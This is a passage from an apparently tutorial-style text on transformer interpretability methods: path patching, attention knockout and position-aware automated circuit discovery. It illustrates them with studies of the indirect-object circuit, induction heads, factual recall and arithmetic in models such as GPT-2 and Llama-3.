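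They then measured what the signal contains using ordinary replacement, substituting the S-inhibition heads' outputs from other prompts and recomputing everything afterwards. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", changes the position of the first "John" but not who the subject is. Outputs from such prompts lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while outputs from prompts with random names in the original arrangement lowered it only to 2.45. The position of the first "John" therefore matters more than the name itself.

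Replacing the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads supports the same account. The drop was at least 88% as large as the drop from replacing the S-inhibition heads when the replacements gave a different position for the first "John", but less than 8% as large when they changed the name and kept the position.

### The heads that a final-position ablation would miss

The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight backup name movers and the three extra heads that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Nine of the 26 act at positions before T: two previous-token heads, three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads. If the account is right, ablating any of these nine only at T should have little effect on the prediction.

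Wang and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they removed groups of heads at those heads' assigned positions. They first ablated everything outside the circuit, using means from the altered prompts, and then removed one group at a time. The table gives the remaining logit difference.

| Group removed | Where the group writes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 |
| Previous-token heads | Token after the first "John" | 1.31 |
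| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads | T | 0.24 |
| Name movers | T | 2.11 |

Removing any of the three groups that write before T at least halves the logit difference. The nine heads' outputs at T did not contribute to this drop, because the experiment had already replaced them with means. But most other heads in the model had also been removed, so the figures may not match the effects in the full model. The baseline is also uncertain, because the table of removals gives a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the main text gives a value within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or about 3.10.

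The name movers write the answer at T, so a final-position ablation should detect them, but ablating all three in the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The negative name movers became less negative, and other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues found these backup heads by repeating the path patching to the final stream after the ablation. This compensation does not affect path patching to the final stream in the normal model, because no head comes after that receiver.

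Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching on a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, and found the circuit there too, with the same kinds of heads and small differences. They then studied prompts that list three coloured objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and ask for the colour of one of them.

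In the colour task too, duplicate-token and induction heads write at the repeated noun. Other heads carry the information to T through their values and direct the final copying heads towards the right colour, whereas S-inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong name. Of the 32 heads that Merullo and colleagues counted as most important for the colour task, 25 also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. Final-position ablation could therefore miss the same kinds of heads on both tasks.

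### Splitting an induction head's inputs

Wang and colleagues replace one route and look for a drop. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) instead keep the routes hypothesized to be important, feed text from another document into all the others, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. To control each route separately, they expand the model into a tree in which every route from input to output has its own copy of the input.

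They tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Head 0.0 is a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads. The data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents. Replacing every route through the two induction heads changed the loss on each token by 0.702 on average, ignoring the sign of the change. If a hypothesis leaves an average change of $U$, the share it explains is

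$$1 - \frac{U}{0.702}.$$

A hypothesis scores 100% if keeping only its routes leaves every loss unchanged, and 0% if doing so preserves the losses no better than replacing both induction heads' outputs entirely.

The simplest hypothesis is that the induction head's value comes directly from the token it attends to, its query directly from the current token, and its key only through the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each part while leaving the other two inputs intact, then tested all three together. They then also let the value and query receive the same tokens through any first-layer head. For the key, they let any first-layer head carry the preceding token but removed information from earlier tokens.

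| Input restricted | Simplest routes | With other first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The value and query improve by more than 20 points because some first-layer heads attend to their own position and write a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads seem to read this copy as well as the original. The key hardly improves, which suggests that it also uses tokens before the preceding one. Head 0.6, for example, attends to several recent tokens.

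Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore let both the key and the query draw on three recent tokens. With the value left intact, the explained share rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. An induction head can match several recent tokens only if first-layer heads write some of them at T, so this change affects what a final-position ablation would find. The experiment extended the key and the query together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from T.

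The three-token version still explained only 55.2% when it restricted all three inputs. The remaining errors showed that head 1.5 also raises the logits of tokens that appeared earlier, whatever came before them. After "Newport Folk", for example, a second "Newport" led the model to predict "Folk" again, but the match with the preceding token did not explain the effect on other repeated tokens. Letting the attended token itself affect head 1.5's key raised the explained share to 73.5%.

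The shares for the separate inputs cannot be added. Restricting the value, query and key to their simplest routes one at a time leaves 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, a total of 133.9%, but restricting all three together leaves 71.8%. One reason is that the measure ignores the sign of each change in loss, so errors that offset each other count separately in the separate tests. The inputs also interact, since a better key helps little if the query is wrong.

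### Two cheaper methods

Path patching requires the experimenter to choose a receiver. Two simpler methods can narrow the choice first, but neither identifies the head that reads the sender's output.

A pattern-preserving ablation keeps all attention weights as they are in the unablated run, which removes every effect through later queries and keys. When it is applied only at earlier positions, the remaining effects pass through value vectors. Comparing it with a full ablation at the same positions shows how much of the effect depends on changes in attention weights. In the idealised induction circuit on "tea cup jar cup", fully ablating the previous-token head lowers the logit difference by 5.84, while the pattern-preserving ablation does not change it, so the whole effect passes through attention weights.

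Fixing the weights also makes the results simpler to combine. As Olsson and colleagues point out, every head in a model without MLPs then acts linearly, and the ablation subtracts exactly the logit terms that pass through the ablated head. No term passes through the same head at two positions, so if the normalisation factors also stay fixed, the final-position and earlier-position effects add up to the all-position effect. MLPs break this additivity because they are nonlinear.

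The published tables of head ablations from Olsson and colleagues use only the pattern-preserving method, so they may understate the importance of previous-token heads.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, the 2025 study that found the two kinds of ablation similar, zeroed one head at a time in small models and tested how well the models' word probabilities then predicted human reading times. It doesn't give figures comparing the two kinds of ablation, and its result may not apply to tasks that depend on precise matching, such as induction.

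Gould and colleagues use the other method, which measures the indirect effect by restoring the head's original output at the very end. When the ablation covers every position, this measurement combines effects through same-position and cross-position routes. With mean ablation, for example, prompts that call for the next item in a series accounted for 6.5% of the indirect effect, and those that call for some later item accounted for 12%. Neither figure shows where later components read the head's output.

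Restricting the ablation to chosen positions separates these effects. With the normalisation factor held fixed,

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = D + (\Delta_{\text{final}} - D) + \Delta_{\text{earlier}} + I,$$

where $D$ is the head's direct effect and $\Delta_{\text{final}} - D$ is its indirect effect at T. Suppose the all-position effect is 3.0, the final-position effect is 0.8, the earlier-position effect is 1.5 and the direct effect is 0.5. The indirect effect over all positions is then 2.5. Only 0.3 of it comes from ablating T alone and 1.5 from ablating earlier positions alone, while the interaction accounts for the other 0.7.

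The table compares what each method can show about a head's output at earlier positions. The pass counts include the normal run but not the runs needed to calculate a mean.

| Method | Routes included | Identifies the receiver | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-position ablation | All cross-position routes | No | 2 |
| The same with attention weights fixed | Routes through later values | No | 2 |
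| All-position ablation with the output restored at the end | All indirect routes, including those at T | No | 2 |
| Path patching | One chosen route | Yes | 4 |

Attention knockout can also narrow the search for the route. It stops one position from attending to another, which tests whether information moves between them.

### How path patching can mislead

The altered prompt determines what the test can detect. If Wang and colleagues had changed only the names and kept their arrangement, they would have found almost no effect from the induction and duplicate-token heads, because these heads mainly pass on information about position. A small path effect therefore shows only that the route carries little of the information that differs between the two prompts.

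In another example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time on average. Replacing the number with noise in the input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing it with a different number left the rate at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. They suggest that these heads detect that a number precedes the hyphen, which is still true when the number is different. Noise would be better for finding such heads, and another number would be better for finding heads that use the number's size. Noise can also disturb the model more than a different number does.

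When a test replaces activations along several routes at once, the replacements should all come from the same altered prompt. If three heads compute the same thing and a later layer averages their outputs, replacements from three different prompts would give that layer a mixture that no real prompt produces.

The number of possible routes is another difficulty. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver. With three inputs per receiver and 14 positions, that makes 399,168 connections to test on the example sentence alone. The first two passes can be reused for every test, and a single third pass for each sender gives the changed inputs of all later heads at every position. But each connection needs its own fourth pass, so testing them all over 200 prompt pairs would take about 80 million passes. There are far more complete routes from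 the input to the logits. Even ignoring positions, MLPs and the type of input, a route can skip each layer or pass through any of its 12 heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, routes.

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these tests by working backwards, looking only for senders to receivers already found. This can miss a head that works mainly through a receiver outside the circuit. To check for omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should lower both logit differences to about the same level. This held for random sets and whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets that left the two as much as 3.09 apart, 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out some components that the model can use when those heads are removed. Automated methods can score many more connections at once,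 usually by approximating the patching result.

Holding heads fixed can hide a real dependence when a route has several steps. For example, the previous-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads through the induction heads. If an experimenter patches a previous-token head at "went" directly into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John", the effect is exactly zero, because the induction heads are fixed and nothing else can carry the change to that position.

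Patching the same head into the induction heads' keys does show an effect, but the fourth pass includes every route from the induction heads to the logits. To test whether the signal continues through the S-inhibition heads, the experimenter needs an extra pass:

1. Save the induction heads' changed keys at "went", as in the usual third pass.
2. Run the original prompt with those keys. Let the induction heads recompute, hold every other head at its normal output, and save the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John".
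3. Run the original prompt again with only those values replaced, and measure the logit difference.

Each further step in the route takes another pass of this kind.

Fixing the other heads can also hide interactions. When several heads are receivers together, path patching computes each one's changed input as if the others had not changed. The outputs of later name movers depend on those of earlier ones, so Wang and colleagues used ordinary replacement when they measured what the S-inhibition heads' signal contains. If two senders supply the same information to a receiver, only patching them together would show their full effect.

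Two routes can also cancel each other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a component that erases a signal already in the residual stream by writing its negative. Replacing only the signal or only its negative changes the output, but replacing both with values from the same altered prompt leaves it almost unchanged. Two routes can therefore each have a large measured effect even though together they barely affect the prediction. When their method keeps routes instead of replacing them, it can also give a perfect score to a hypothesis that omits some of the heads involved. For example, if five identical heads decide an output by majority vote, keeping any three preserves the output.

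Averaging across prompts can hide an effect. If a route raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore prefer measures that count every change as positive. For a single route, the experimenter can report both the average absolute change and the ordinary average, since the ordinary average shows whether the route helps or harms the correct answer.

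## Blocking attention between positions

Path patching tests the connection between two chosen heads. Attention knockout is coarser and doesn't require choosing heads. It shows whether the final position T depends on attention to a particular earlier position, and in which layers.

### Removing a connection

To stop position $t$ from attending to position $s$, the experimenter sets $t$'s attention score for $s$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight $a_{ts}$ then becomes zero, so neither the key nor the value at $s$ affects the output at $t$. The experimenter does this in every head of a layer, usually for several consecutive layers. The causal mask hides later tokens in the same way.

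Ablating a head removes its output from the input to every later component. Attention knockout instead stops one position from attending to another position $s$. This blocks all the information that attention would have moved directly from $s$, including the token's embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs at $s$.

The idealised induction circuit on "tea cup jar cup" shows the difference. The metric is again the logit of "jar" minus the logit of "tea".

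| Intervention | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 5.84 |
| Zero the previous-token head at position 3 | 0.00 |
| Block T from position 3 in the second layer | −2.00 |
| Block T from position 2 in the second layer | 5.88 |
| Block position 3 from position 2 in the first layer | 0.00 |

Zeroing the previous-token head still lets the induction head read "jar" itself, but blocking attention from T to position 3 removes "jar" as well. The induction head then divides its attention equally among the other three tokens, one of which is "tea", and the logit difference becomes negative.

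### How facts reach the final position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used it to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 on 1,209 prompts and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

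For each layer, they blocked attention from T to either the subject tokens or the relation tokens in a window around that layer. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model's layers.

Blocking the relation tokens had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. In their account, T first collects the relation and then uses it to extract the right fact about the subject. The subject information arrived at the same depth whether the subject came first or later in the sentence, so the order of the two stages does not simply follow word order.

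The 60% figure overstates how much T depends on information about the subject. Blocking attention to the first token lowers the probability substantially whatever that token is, and in many prompts the first token is part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues did not block the first token, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. For the relation tokens in GPT-J, the drop across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both kinds of token still had clear peaks, at different layers, which supports the existence of two stages more strongly than the size of their effects.

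In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 672 facts. They included Mamba models, whose state-space layers have no softmax attention but can be written as weighted sums over earlier positions, so an experimenter can set individual weights to zero. Blocking the subject tokens in layers somewhat past the middle clearly hurt performance in every model. The models varied more in where they depended on the relation tokens, with GPT-2 relying on them in very early layers and the Mamba models in late ones.

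Geva and colleagues also examined which components wrote the subject information. They zeroed the MLP outputs at the last subject token over ten consecutive layers of GPT-2, then counted how many of the 50 words ranked highest in the residual stream there were related to the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Ablating only the heads at the subject tokens would therefore miss most of the information that builds up there, whereas attention knockout blocks it along with everything else at those tokens.

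### Information that arrives through a third position

Blocking attention from T to a position does not remove everything that position contributes. In the four-token example, the prediction depends on the first "cup", at position 2, but the logit difference stays at 5.88 when T is blocked from attending to it. The information has already moved to position 3, and T gets it from there. Only blocking attention from position 3 to position 2 breaks this route.

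The factual prompts show the same pattern. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues blocked T from attending to all the subject tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if T could still attend to the last subject token, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. The last subject token must therefore have received the necessary information from the earlier ones.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced such relays through several positions. They took English words that Llama 2 7B normally represents as one token and split them into two to six pieces. Near the end of the model, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the residual stream for the intact word. A similarity close to one means that the model has assembled the word from its pieces.

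To find the relays, they paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion", where the model assembled one word well and the other badly. They ran the model on the well-assembled word and, at one layer, replaced the stream at an intermediate piece with the stream from the same position in the other word. Both words have the same token there, so the replacement can change only information that came from earlier positions. If the similarity at the last piece falls, the intermediate position was passing on information about the first piece.

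In five-piece words, each intermediate position relayed information over two to three layers, and this range moved about one layer deeper with each position. The second piece had its largest effect at layer 2, counting from zero, in both three-piece and five-piece words, so the timing depends on a piece's distance from the start of the word rather than the word's length.

Replacing the streams at all the intermediate positions together lowered the similarity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The joint drop was 1.4 times the sum of the separate drops in four-piece words and 1.6 times in five-piece words. When the stream at only one position is replaced, the other positions partly compensate, so testing them one at a time underestimates their effect, as a sweep over positions does.

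Even the joint drop is probably an underestimate. The replacement happens at a single layer, so an intermediate position can regain the information by attending to the first piece again in later layers. The last piece can also attend to the first piece directly. However, the replacement could inflate the drop, because supplying information about a different word may do more harm than supplying none.

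An experimenter can remove every route from a position by blocking all later positions from attending to it in every layer. This is equivalent to deleting the token while keeping the other tokens' position numbers. It shows whether the token matters, but not how its information travels. Blocking one later position at a time from attending to the token, with other connections intact, can show which positions relay the information, provided the experimenter also blocks combinations of positions.

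### When a final-position intervention is enough

After some layer, T may already hold all the information from the rest of the prompt that the metric depends on. The experimenter can find this boundary by blocking T's attention to all earlier positions in layer $b$ and every later layer, then finding the lowest $b$ that leaves the metric unchanged.

Only heads in layers above $h$ can read what a head in layer $h$ wrote at earlier positions. If $h \ge b - 1$, those heads are all in layer $b$ or above, where the task no longer requires attention from T to earlier positions. A final-position ablation then captures the head's whole contribution to the task, as it does for last-layer heads. The test does not show this for heads below layer $b-1$, so the experimenter still has to ablate the earlier positions.

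The test is more reliable if it measures the logit difference as well as accuracy, because a model can keep giving the right answer while the logit difference shrinks. It also helps to replace the streams at earlier positions with those from another prompt. Even if the information at those positions is unnecessary, T still reads it in the intact model, so false information there could affect the result at T.

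*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, the study of three-digit addition that zeroed all attention output from a chosen layer onwards, includes a replacement test of this kind. The test used pairs of addition prompts with different sums, such as 423 and 750. Replacing the stream at T alone never produced the other prompt's answer at any layer up to 16, but always did from layer 17 onwards, even though every earlier position still held the original numbers. Replacing the streams at all the earlier positions instead produced the other prompt's answer about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never after that.

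The zeroing test gives a consistent result, though the study's text and table differ by one layer. In the text, removing attention from layer 17 onwards is harmless. In the table, accuracy is about 0% when attention is removed from layers 17 to 32 and at least 99.9% when it is removed from layers 18 to 32. Both would be correct if layers are numbered from zero in the text and from one in the table.

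A study of mental arithmetic on the same model, Llama-3-8B, supports this reading. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least communication between positions that still lets the model answer prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". They restricted the model in three stages:

1. In the first 15 layers, no position receives information about the particular numbers at other positions.
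2. In the next two layers, T can read every position, while each other position can read only itself and the start marker.
3. In all remaining layers, T too can read only itself and the start marker.

With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that it solved normally. Accuracy collapsed when the first stage was one layer longer or when T had only one layer in which to read. T therefore has to read the numbers in layers 15 and 16 (counting from zero). The last necessary read, in layer 16, matches the addition study if that study's text also counts from zero.

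The first stage uses a replacement that Mamidanna and colleagues call context-aware mean ablation. At each position, it substitutes the average stream over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere:

$$\tilde x_t = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[x_t(p') \,\big|\, p'_t = p_t\big],$$

where $p$ is the current prompt and $p'$ is drawn from prompts for the same task. At the position of "20", for example, the average keeps the identity of that number and the fact that the prompt is a sum. It removes whatever the position had learned about 42 and 15.

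This choice matters because the restricted model answered nothing correctly when each position could instead attend only to itself and the start marker during the first 15 layers. The early layers evidently use attention to register something general about the prompt, such as its arithmetic form. A plain knockout there would remove this information and could wrongly suggest that the numbers had already begun to move between positions. One could also use the same average to ablate a head at earlier positions, where it would remove only what the head had gathered from other tokens.

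Unlike word assembly, these sums do not require any position except T to receive information about numbers at other positions, so the model can do without relays. This may depend on the tokenizer giving each number a single token. Mamidanna and colleagues did not test models that split numbers into digits, which might first need to assemble each number across positions.

The boundary holds only for the tasks and models tested. The restricted version of Llama-3-8B solved all the prompts of the form "The sum of A and B is" that the full model solved. It solved 0.5% of the prompts that used a word problem about cookies and 0.1% of those that used a short Python program, although the full model solved nearly all of both. These failures could come from any of the three stages, so they don't show where the boundary lies for those prompts.

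In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the best compromise let T attend to earlier tokens in seven or eight layers instead of two, and the restricted models still solved only 62% and 65%, respectively, of the two-number additions that the full models got right. Neither model had a sharp boundary. The boundary can also shift with longer answers, since each new token may need to attend to the prompt again.

### Attention weights after a knockout

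The softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so blocking some positions increases the weights on the rest. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions, the new weight on any other position $r$ is

$$a'_{tr} = \frac{a_{tr}}{1 - \sum_{s \in B} a_{ts}}.$$

This is exact in the first blocked layer. In later layers, the attention scores may also have changed. Blocking positions that had 5% of the attention barely changes the other weights, but blocking positions that had 60% multiplies them by 2.5. The head then writes an unusually large amount of information from the unblocked positions at T, which may make the prediction worse.

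In the four-token example, blocking T from position 3 lowers the logit difference by 7.84. Zeroing the weight after the softmax instead, and leaving the other weights unchanged, lowers it by 5.88. The remaining 1.96 comes from the extra attention to "tea" in the first version. Running both versions is a quick way to check for this problem, although zeroing the weight makes the head's output smaller than usual, which could have effects of its own.

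Blocking attention to the first token causes the most trouble because so many heads attend to it. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking the start marker severely reduced performance, so they always let other positions attend to it. If the prompts don't begin with a shared marker, the first token may carry relevant information, as it did in many of the factual prompts, so the experimenter should report results with and without attention to it. Endy and colleagues found no comparable dependence on the first token in the Mamba models.

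Control knockouts can show whether renormalisation explains a result. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. The model is an encoder, so it has no causal mask, and it scores each option at a marker token before that option. The marker corresponds to T in a language model. When they moved each name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version of the model still followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

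Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered this rate to 16.2%. Accuracy on questions with the original names hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question changed the rate by at most 2.8 points in any four-layer window, even though the markers attended more to the question than to the names in the middle layers. Renormalisation alone therefore probably does not explain the effect of blocking the names.

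A knockout can also raise the probability of the correct answer. In two Mamba models, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised that probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. A changed prediction therefore does not by itself show what information the blocked connection carried.

### The choice of window

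A window that is too narrow can miss information that moves over several layers. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found no significant change when they blocked attention to the relation tokens in one layer at a time, though wider windows had clear effects. The same information can reach T in a neighbouring layer, or may already have reached it before the window begins. Geva and colleagues used windows mainly to reduce this leakage, and they acknowledge that it can still occur.

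Wide windows block more routes but locate them less precisely. They also disturb small models more. Endy and colleagues note that nine layers make up 37.5% of their smallest models, where the pattern looked different from the one in larger models until they narrowed the window. Reporting results for several widths, with each width also given as a share of the model's depth, makes studies easier to compare.

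Khan and colleagues found that blocking attention to the names in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of following the name by 41.2 points. Blocking it in any one of three other layers lowered the rate by at least five points. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together lowered the rate by 50.7 points. Layer 16 accounts for much of the effect, but other layers can partly replace it.

### Backup routes

A connection may carry information even if blocking it changes nothing, because another route may supply the same information or later heads may compensate at T, as in self-repair. The experimenter should therefore block suspected alternatives together as well as separately.

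In versions of their model that Khan and colleagues had trained with randomised names, information from the names still reached the markers, but the descriptions normally outweighed it. One of these versions followed the misplaced name on only 11.2% of questions, and blocking attention from the markers to the names lowered this to 4.7%. When they instead blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions, the randomised versions followed the names on 56 to 58% of questions, so the small effect of the first block did not mean that training had removed the connection.

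Conversely, a large drop doesn't prove that information has to cross the connection in those layers. In the full Llama-3-8B, blocking T's reads in layer 13 hurt performance on sums of the form A − B − C. Yet the restricted model, in which T receives no information about the particular numbers until layer 15, solved 99.5% of these sums. The block in layer 13 may have disturbed something other than the transfer of the numbers, but Mamidanna and colleagues leave the question open.

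### Finding the heads involved

A knockout identifies the two positions and the layers where one reads from the other, but not the heads that do the reading. It provides even less evidence about what wrote the information.

The experimenter can look for the reading heads by removing heads one at a time within the window. Mamidanna and colleagues started with the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of the restricted model and repeatedly removed the one that mattered least. On three-number additions, accuracy was still 95.5% with 59 heads removed. Of the remaining five, one attended from T mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third.

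Other behaviour depends on many heads at once. On Khan and colleagues' held-out question types, the knockout in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 19.4%, while ablating the ten most important heads lowered it only to 66.9%. Ablating 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%, because those heads also have other functions. Attention weights could not replace these tests. The average weight on the names was a fair guide to which windows mattered, but a single head's weight did not correlate with the effect of ablating it.

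Heads can also matter mainly in combination. Busigin and Pinter studied words split into two pieces, copying head outputs at the last piece from well-assembled words into badly assembled ones. Copying the output of one head in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap between the two groups of words, and copying two others together closed 7%, but copying all three closed 39%.

Finding the component that wrote the information requires a further test, such as combining knockout with head ablation. The experimenter ablates a candidate head at position $s$, first in the normal model and then with T blocked from attending to $s$ in every layer. If the ablation has an effect only in the normal model, that effect depended on T attending to $s$ directly. If much of the effect remains when T is blocked, the head's output at $s$ also reaches T through a third position.

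In the four-token example, zeroing the previous-token head at position 3 lowers the logit difference from 5.84 to 0. When T cannot attend to position 3, the logit difference is −2.00 with or without the head. This confirms that the head's output reaches T through that connection. In a larger model, many heads could read the output from position 3, and path patching can show which ones do.

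## Searching for circuits position by position

Path patching and attention knockout are practical when the experimenter already suspects which positions matter. Otherwise, automated circuit discovery can search the whole model for a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that can still perform a task after the experimenter ablates everything else.

The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, MLPs, token embeddings and logits. An edge runs from one node to another that reads its output. A program scores each edge by its effect on a metric such as the logit difference, then prunes the lowest-scoring edges.

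The ACDC algorithm measures these effects directly by replacing the value on one edge at a time with the value from an altered prompt. Each test takes a forward pass, which makes ACDC too slow for large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion MLP neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron is counted once per position.

Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

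$$g(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which the metric changes with the input to $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide what the formula needs for every component at once.

### One score for all positions

Many automated methods add up an edge's scores over all positions and then keep or remove the edge everywhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show how this can hide an important edge. In their illustration, three edges have these scores:

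| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects but the lowest total, so the program would prune it first. An all-position ablation can similarly hide a head with opposing effects.

Adding scores across positions can also favour edges with smaller effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both.

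Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts. They ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel. Letting scores cancel across positions within each prompt changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made by a single method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of the sum of their absolute scores, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

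Making a single decision per edge does not show at which positions the edge matters, even when the scores are accurate. In the idealised induction circuit on "tea cup jar cup", the induction head needs the previous-token head's output only at position 3, but a circuit without positions must keep the edge between the two heads at all four. A reader of that circuit would learn that the previous-token head matters, but not that ablating it at the final position T would have no effect.

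### A separate edge at each position

To solve this, Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching. It has four steps:

1. Give every component its own node at each position. The previous-token head in the four-token example becomes four nodes.
2. Score the edges between components at the same position, using the gradient formula above. Each edge into a head has separate versions for the head's query, key and value.
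3. Score the edges that cross positions. These run within a single attention head, from its node at an earlier position $s$ to its node at $t$.
4. Build the circuit backwards from the logits at T.

The third step needs its own formula. For each pair of positions, the program calculates what the head would write at $t$ if one input came from the altered prompt. The change in the head's output is

$$\begin{aligned}
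\text{value:}\quad & a_{ts}\, W_O (v'_s - v_s), \\
\text{key or query:}\quad & W_O \sum_{r \le t} (a'_{tr} - a_{tr})\, v_r .
\end{aligned}$$

Replacing the value does not change the attention weights. Replacing the key changes the score between $t$ and $s$ from $q_t \cdot k_s$ to $q_t \cdot k'_s$, and the program recomputes the softmax to get the new weights $a'_{tr}$. Replacing the query changes only the score for position $s$, to $q'_t \cdot k_s$, so the method can show which earlier token a change in the query affects. The program then multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of the metric at that output.

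The last step starts with a circuit that contains only the logits at T. The program repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit, along with the component that edge comes from, until the circuit has the chosen number of edges. It then removes any component with no path back to a token embedding. Wang and colleagues also worked backwards when they traced the indirect-object circuit by hand, but they had to choose the receivers and positions at each stage.

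### Matching positions across prompts

As with sweeps over positions, these scores can be averaged over prompts only if each position has the same role in every prompt. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" break this rule. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the event, the starting year and the final token, and call the list of spans a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" both belong to the event span, which counts as one position in the search.

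For each prompt, the program adds the scores of all the token-level edges between two spans, then averages these sums over the prompts. Both steps keep the signs, so scores can still cancel within a span or between prompts. Short spans reduce the cancellation within a span. Kramár and colleagues avoid cancellation between prompts by taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging.

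The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. Indirect-object prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" put the two roles in opposite orders, so Haklay and colleagues searched for a circuit in each group separately. Putting both names in one span would allow the groups to be combined, but it would mix the signals from the two names.

Writing a schema by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task. Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas and divide the prompts. In one version, they gave Claude a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's metric was most sensitive. They counted a division as valid if its spans were in order and covered every token once. They ran the process three times and used the best run, in which 92.4 to 100% of the divisions were valid. In the worst single run, 48.1% were valid. A valid division can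 still be wrong, and agreement with a human's labels ranged from 81.5 to 100%.

The choice of spans affected the circuits. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the human schema and the schema written with the mask both separated "17" from "41" in the starting year, but the schema written without the mask put all four digits in one span. The small circuits found with that schema reproduced the model's behaviour less well, probably because only the last two digits determine which completions are valid.

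### Faithfulness and circuit size

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when the experimenter ablates every edge outside it. Haklay and colleagues measure this in two ways:

- **Soft faithfulness** is the circuit's value on the metric divided by the full model's. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 3.0 in the circuit, soft faithfulness is 75%.
- **Hard faithfulness** is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token at T.

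They tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts and on the prompts about years, where the ending year must be later than the starting one. They tested Llama-3-8B on indirect-object prompts and on Winobias, a set of sentences about gender and occupations. Each search used 500 prompts, and each faithfulness test used another 500.

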